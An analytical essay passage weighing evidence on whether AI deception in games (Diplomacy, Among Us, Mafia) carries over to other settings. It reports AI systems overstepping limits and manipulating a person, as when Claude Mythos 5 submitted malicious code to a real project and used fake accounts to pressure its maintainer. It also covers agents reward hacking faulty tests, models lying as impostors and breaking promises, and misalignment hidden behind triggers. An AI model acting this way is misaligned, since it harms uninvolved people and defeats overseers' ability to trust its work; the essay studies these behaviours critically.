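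The survey's main evidence from games is *Hoodwinked* (2023) by O'Gara, who also co-wrote the survey. In its game, the players are trapped in a house, and one of them is secretly a killer. After each murder, the survivors talk and then vote to banish somebody. OpenAI's models often killed a player when nobody else was in the room, then denied it. In one game, an eyewitness accused GPT-4, which replied that it had been in the bathroom the whole time and that the witness was framing it.

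More advanced models were better killers than less advanced ones in 18 of 24 comparisons, and O'Gara suggests that this was because they were better at deceiving the other players during discussion. That is decent evidence that skill at deception grew with general ability. It is much weaker evidence about how inclined the models were to deceive, because a killer who confessed would have been playing the game badly.

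Other experiments in the survey have the same problem. In one, GPT-4 had to advise a burglar which of two rooms to look in, and it sent him to the room with the cheap item 98.33% of the time, which most people would consider the right answer. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of text adventure games, is a little more informative because players can choose between ethical and unethical actions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were best at reaching their goals but behaved least ethically. However, nobody tested how those agents behaved outside the games.

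### Language models play Diplomacy

Since then, researchers have tested general-purpose models in Diplomacy, the game CICERO played. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and lets any language model negotiate and give orders. The model being tested always played France. In the main benchmark, Devstral Small, a small open model, played the other six powers.

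The researchers tracked the promises four models made while playing France, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Kimi K2 broke the largest, 51.2%.

This result can't be compared directly with CICERO's much lower figure. CICERO broke a commitment in under 1% of all its messages, but the study left out the share of promises it broke. Duffy and colleagues measured that share, though for different systems playing against different opponents.

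The rates also varied a lot with the kind of promise:

| Model | Non-aggression pacts broken | Promises not to interfere broken | Promised joint attacks broken | Promises of support broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

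Duffy and colleagues think the pattern suggests an "emergent understanding of strategic cost", with models breaking the promises that would most limit their freedom. Mistakes in writing orders could also explain it. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a correct support order, and the researchers found that models rarely used these orders and often got them wrong. Across the benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it may well have marked a promise as broken when a model meant to keep it but wrote the order incorrectly.

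Clumsiness is a weaker explanation for the broken non-aggression pacts, because a player can keep a pact by doing nothing. The models also differed most on these pacts. Kimi K2 broke them more than twice as often as Gemini did, while the two models' rates for joint attacks and support differed by no more than six percentage points. Kimi K2 made more promises of the kind that all the models tended to break, but that explains little of the gap, because it would still have broken about 48% of its promises with Gemini's mix.

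So these models probably differed in how ready they were to attack a player they had promised to leave alone. But eight games each is a small sample, and the judging was only moderately reliable. In a check on 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance. A broken pact is also not necessarily a lie, since a model may have changed its plan after agreeing to the pact, as CICERO did.

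Another result is some evidence against the headlines. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same in games with negotiation, but when Duffy and colleagues removed the messages, o3 was clearly ahead, by 3.1 points. They had suspected that good relationships made a model reluctant to take territory from its allies, and they read this result as support. If they are right, talking made o3 behave somewhat better than was good for its score. But they compared only two models, and other explanations are possible, such as o3 being worse at negotiating than at planning moves.

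In a separate persuasion experiment in the same paper, the researchers told a model playing Turkey which method to use on six hostile neighbours. Lies won over a neighbour 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command did so 31% of the time. Appeals to reason had little success. Mistral Small played all the neighbours, so these figures reflect its gullibility as well as the persuading model's ability. They don't show whether a model would lie without being told to.

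### Among Us and Mafia

Among Us is a video game in which most players are crew members with chores to do, while a few are impostors who try to kill them. When a body is found, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to throw out. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the game and tested 18 language models in it. They explained the rules and each player's objective in the prompts, but did not tell any player to lie. This is an improvement on ordering a model to deceive, though an impostor has few honest ways to win.

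Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on plain factual questions. Some questions followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest model, and others followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. In their LessWrong post on the project, they report that these probes "generalize really well" to the game.

Something about deception does carry over, then, since the internal state of a model lying about facts on request apparently resembles that of a model lying as an impostor. Anyone building a lie detector could train it on examples that are easy to produce and use it where real lies are hard to collect. But this resemblance only helps with recognizing lies, so the probes can't be used to predict whether a model that lies as an impostor would also lie in other work.

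Impostors in other studies were less brazen than the killers in *Hoodwinked*. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2, a 2024 model from Meta. Most of the deception was vague or hedged talk, and outright falsehoods were rare. Deception increased when players were under social pressure but had no reliable link to winning. Winning depended much more on the number of impostors and whether the crew managed to vote people out.

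Kao (2026) seems to find the opposite in *Hidden in Plain Text*. Kao ran 35 games of Mafia, a similar party game, with GPT-4o in every role, and had GPT-4 Turbo guess from the transcripts who the killers were. It did worse on these games than on games between people, and Kao concludes that language models deceive more effectively. They may, but it is also possible that GPT-4o's innocent players sounded much like its killers. That would make the killers hard to identify even if they weren't deceiving skillfully.

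None of these games shows what the players would do in another setting. To find out, researchers could rank several models by how much they deceive in a game, then check whether the ranking holds elsewhere. *Four Bridges* (2026) has a good design for the first step. Four models play together, and one of them secretly knows which room is deadly. Each of eight frontier models gets the secret in 49 runs, against the same mix of opponents, so a difference between models can't be due to their opponents. The second step would be to measure how much the same models deceive in ordinary work.

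### Cheating outside games

The most direct recent test of carry-over used programming tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could still cheat by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. Researchers call getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring "reward hacking". It is related to deception because code that passes the tests looks correct when it isn't.

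In Vaid's experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted it, 94% cheated too.

To test whether cheating would carry over, Vaid gave agents a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. These agents worked on both problems in one conversation, with the first still in view. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where the record did not mark any work as accepted, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

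The habit therefore seems to have depended mostly on the conversation, which makes sense because the experiments didn't retrain the model. The new problem was also very similar to the old one, so even the 70% is evidence only of carry-over between two programming tasks.

Vaid's results on permission are more relevant to games. When the instructions to lone agents mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. A game's rules give much stronger permission than that sentence. If models are this sensitive to hints about what a setting allows, then a model that lies as an impostor, where the rules encourage it, may be honest where they don't. But a workplace can accidentally suggest that cheating is allowed, as the faulty test more or less did.

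The models also differed in how often they copied an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Three of the OpenAI models cheated in 9% to 44% of cases at first, and in 58% to 96% once the record showed an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another coding study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The results don't conflict, because the studies tested different versions, but Vaid warns that the order of the models may depend on the setting. If the ranking might change between two coding experiments, a company shouldn't rely on Among Us to decide which model to trust with its accounts.

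### Does training spread or stay put?

A lasting habit would have to come from training. Vaid cites several earlier studies in which models that learned reward hacking on some tasks went on to do it in unrelated ones. This is the best support for a version of Park's warning, because it means that a model can learn something more general than the trick it was rewarded for. It is still a guess that the same would happen with deception learned in games. Bluffing is allowed in poker, unlike cheating on a coding test, so a model might well learn different things from the two.

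There is also evidence that the effects of training often fail to carry over to new contexts. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026). The team has unusually good access to the models, but its judgement concerns attempts to make a model behave well, and bad habits could carry over more easily or less easily.

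Good behaviour does sometimes carry over to other tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failings, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer audits and on larger models. This finding and Lindsey's could easily both be true, because a benchmark and an audit for deception are fairly similar, while Lindsey was writing about the whole range of things people use Claude for.

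It is also hard to show that a bad habit has stayed narrow. Training a model on something narrow can lead to broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns in its subtitle that common interventions "can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers". If a fix only hides the misbehaviour, a model could pass every test that lacks the trigger.

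Vaid, Lindsey, and Chen and colleagues wrote about tasks other than games, while the studies of Diplomacy, Among Us and Mafia covered only behavior in those games. None of them trained one copy of a model to win a game by deceiving people and another to win a game where deception is useless, then compared how honest the two were at other work. Until someone runs that experiment, Park's claim is a reasonable hypothesis with little evidence to support it.

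### An attack on a real person

General-purpose models have deceived people outside games, whether or not deception carries over from games. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, although AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, of which this was the worst.

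The maintainer had not agreed to play anything, which makes this much better evidence for concern about current agents than a stab in Diplomacy.

In the follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its work so far to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 such edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

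Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they say confirming this would take detailed information about the training. If they are right, good behaviour in conversation failed to carry over to the task, which is almost the reverse of Park's worry that bad behaviour would spread from a harmless setting to a serious one.

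There is a faint connection with games, because during the original test Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Its reasons for seeing them this way were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep one. A model that is honest everywhere except in games is safe only if it can tell when it is in a game. But the replays suggest that confusion was only part of the problem, because the model kept attacking in situations where it would say, if asked, that the target was real.

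This doesn't show that the survey was right about what CICERO implied. Mythos 5 is a general-purpose agent that Anthropic trained differently and several years later, and neither investigation traces the attack to anything the model learned from a game. People who dismissed the CICERO story in 2024 as a fuss about Diplomacy had as much reason to be alarmed by the 2026 incident as people who took the story seriously.
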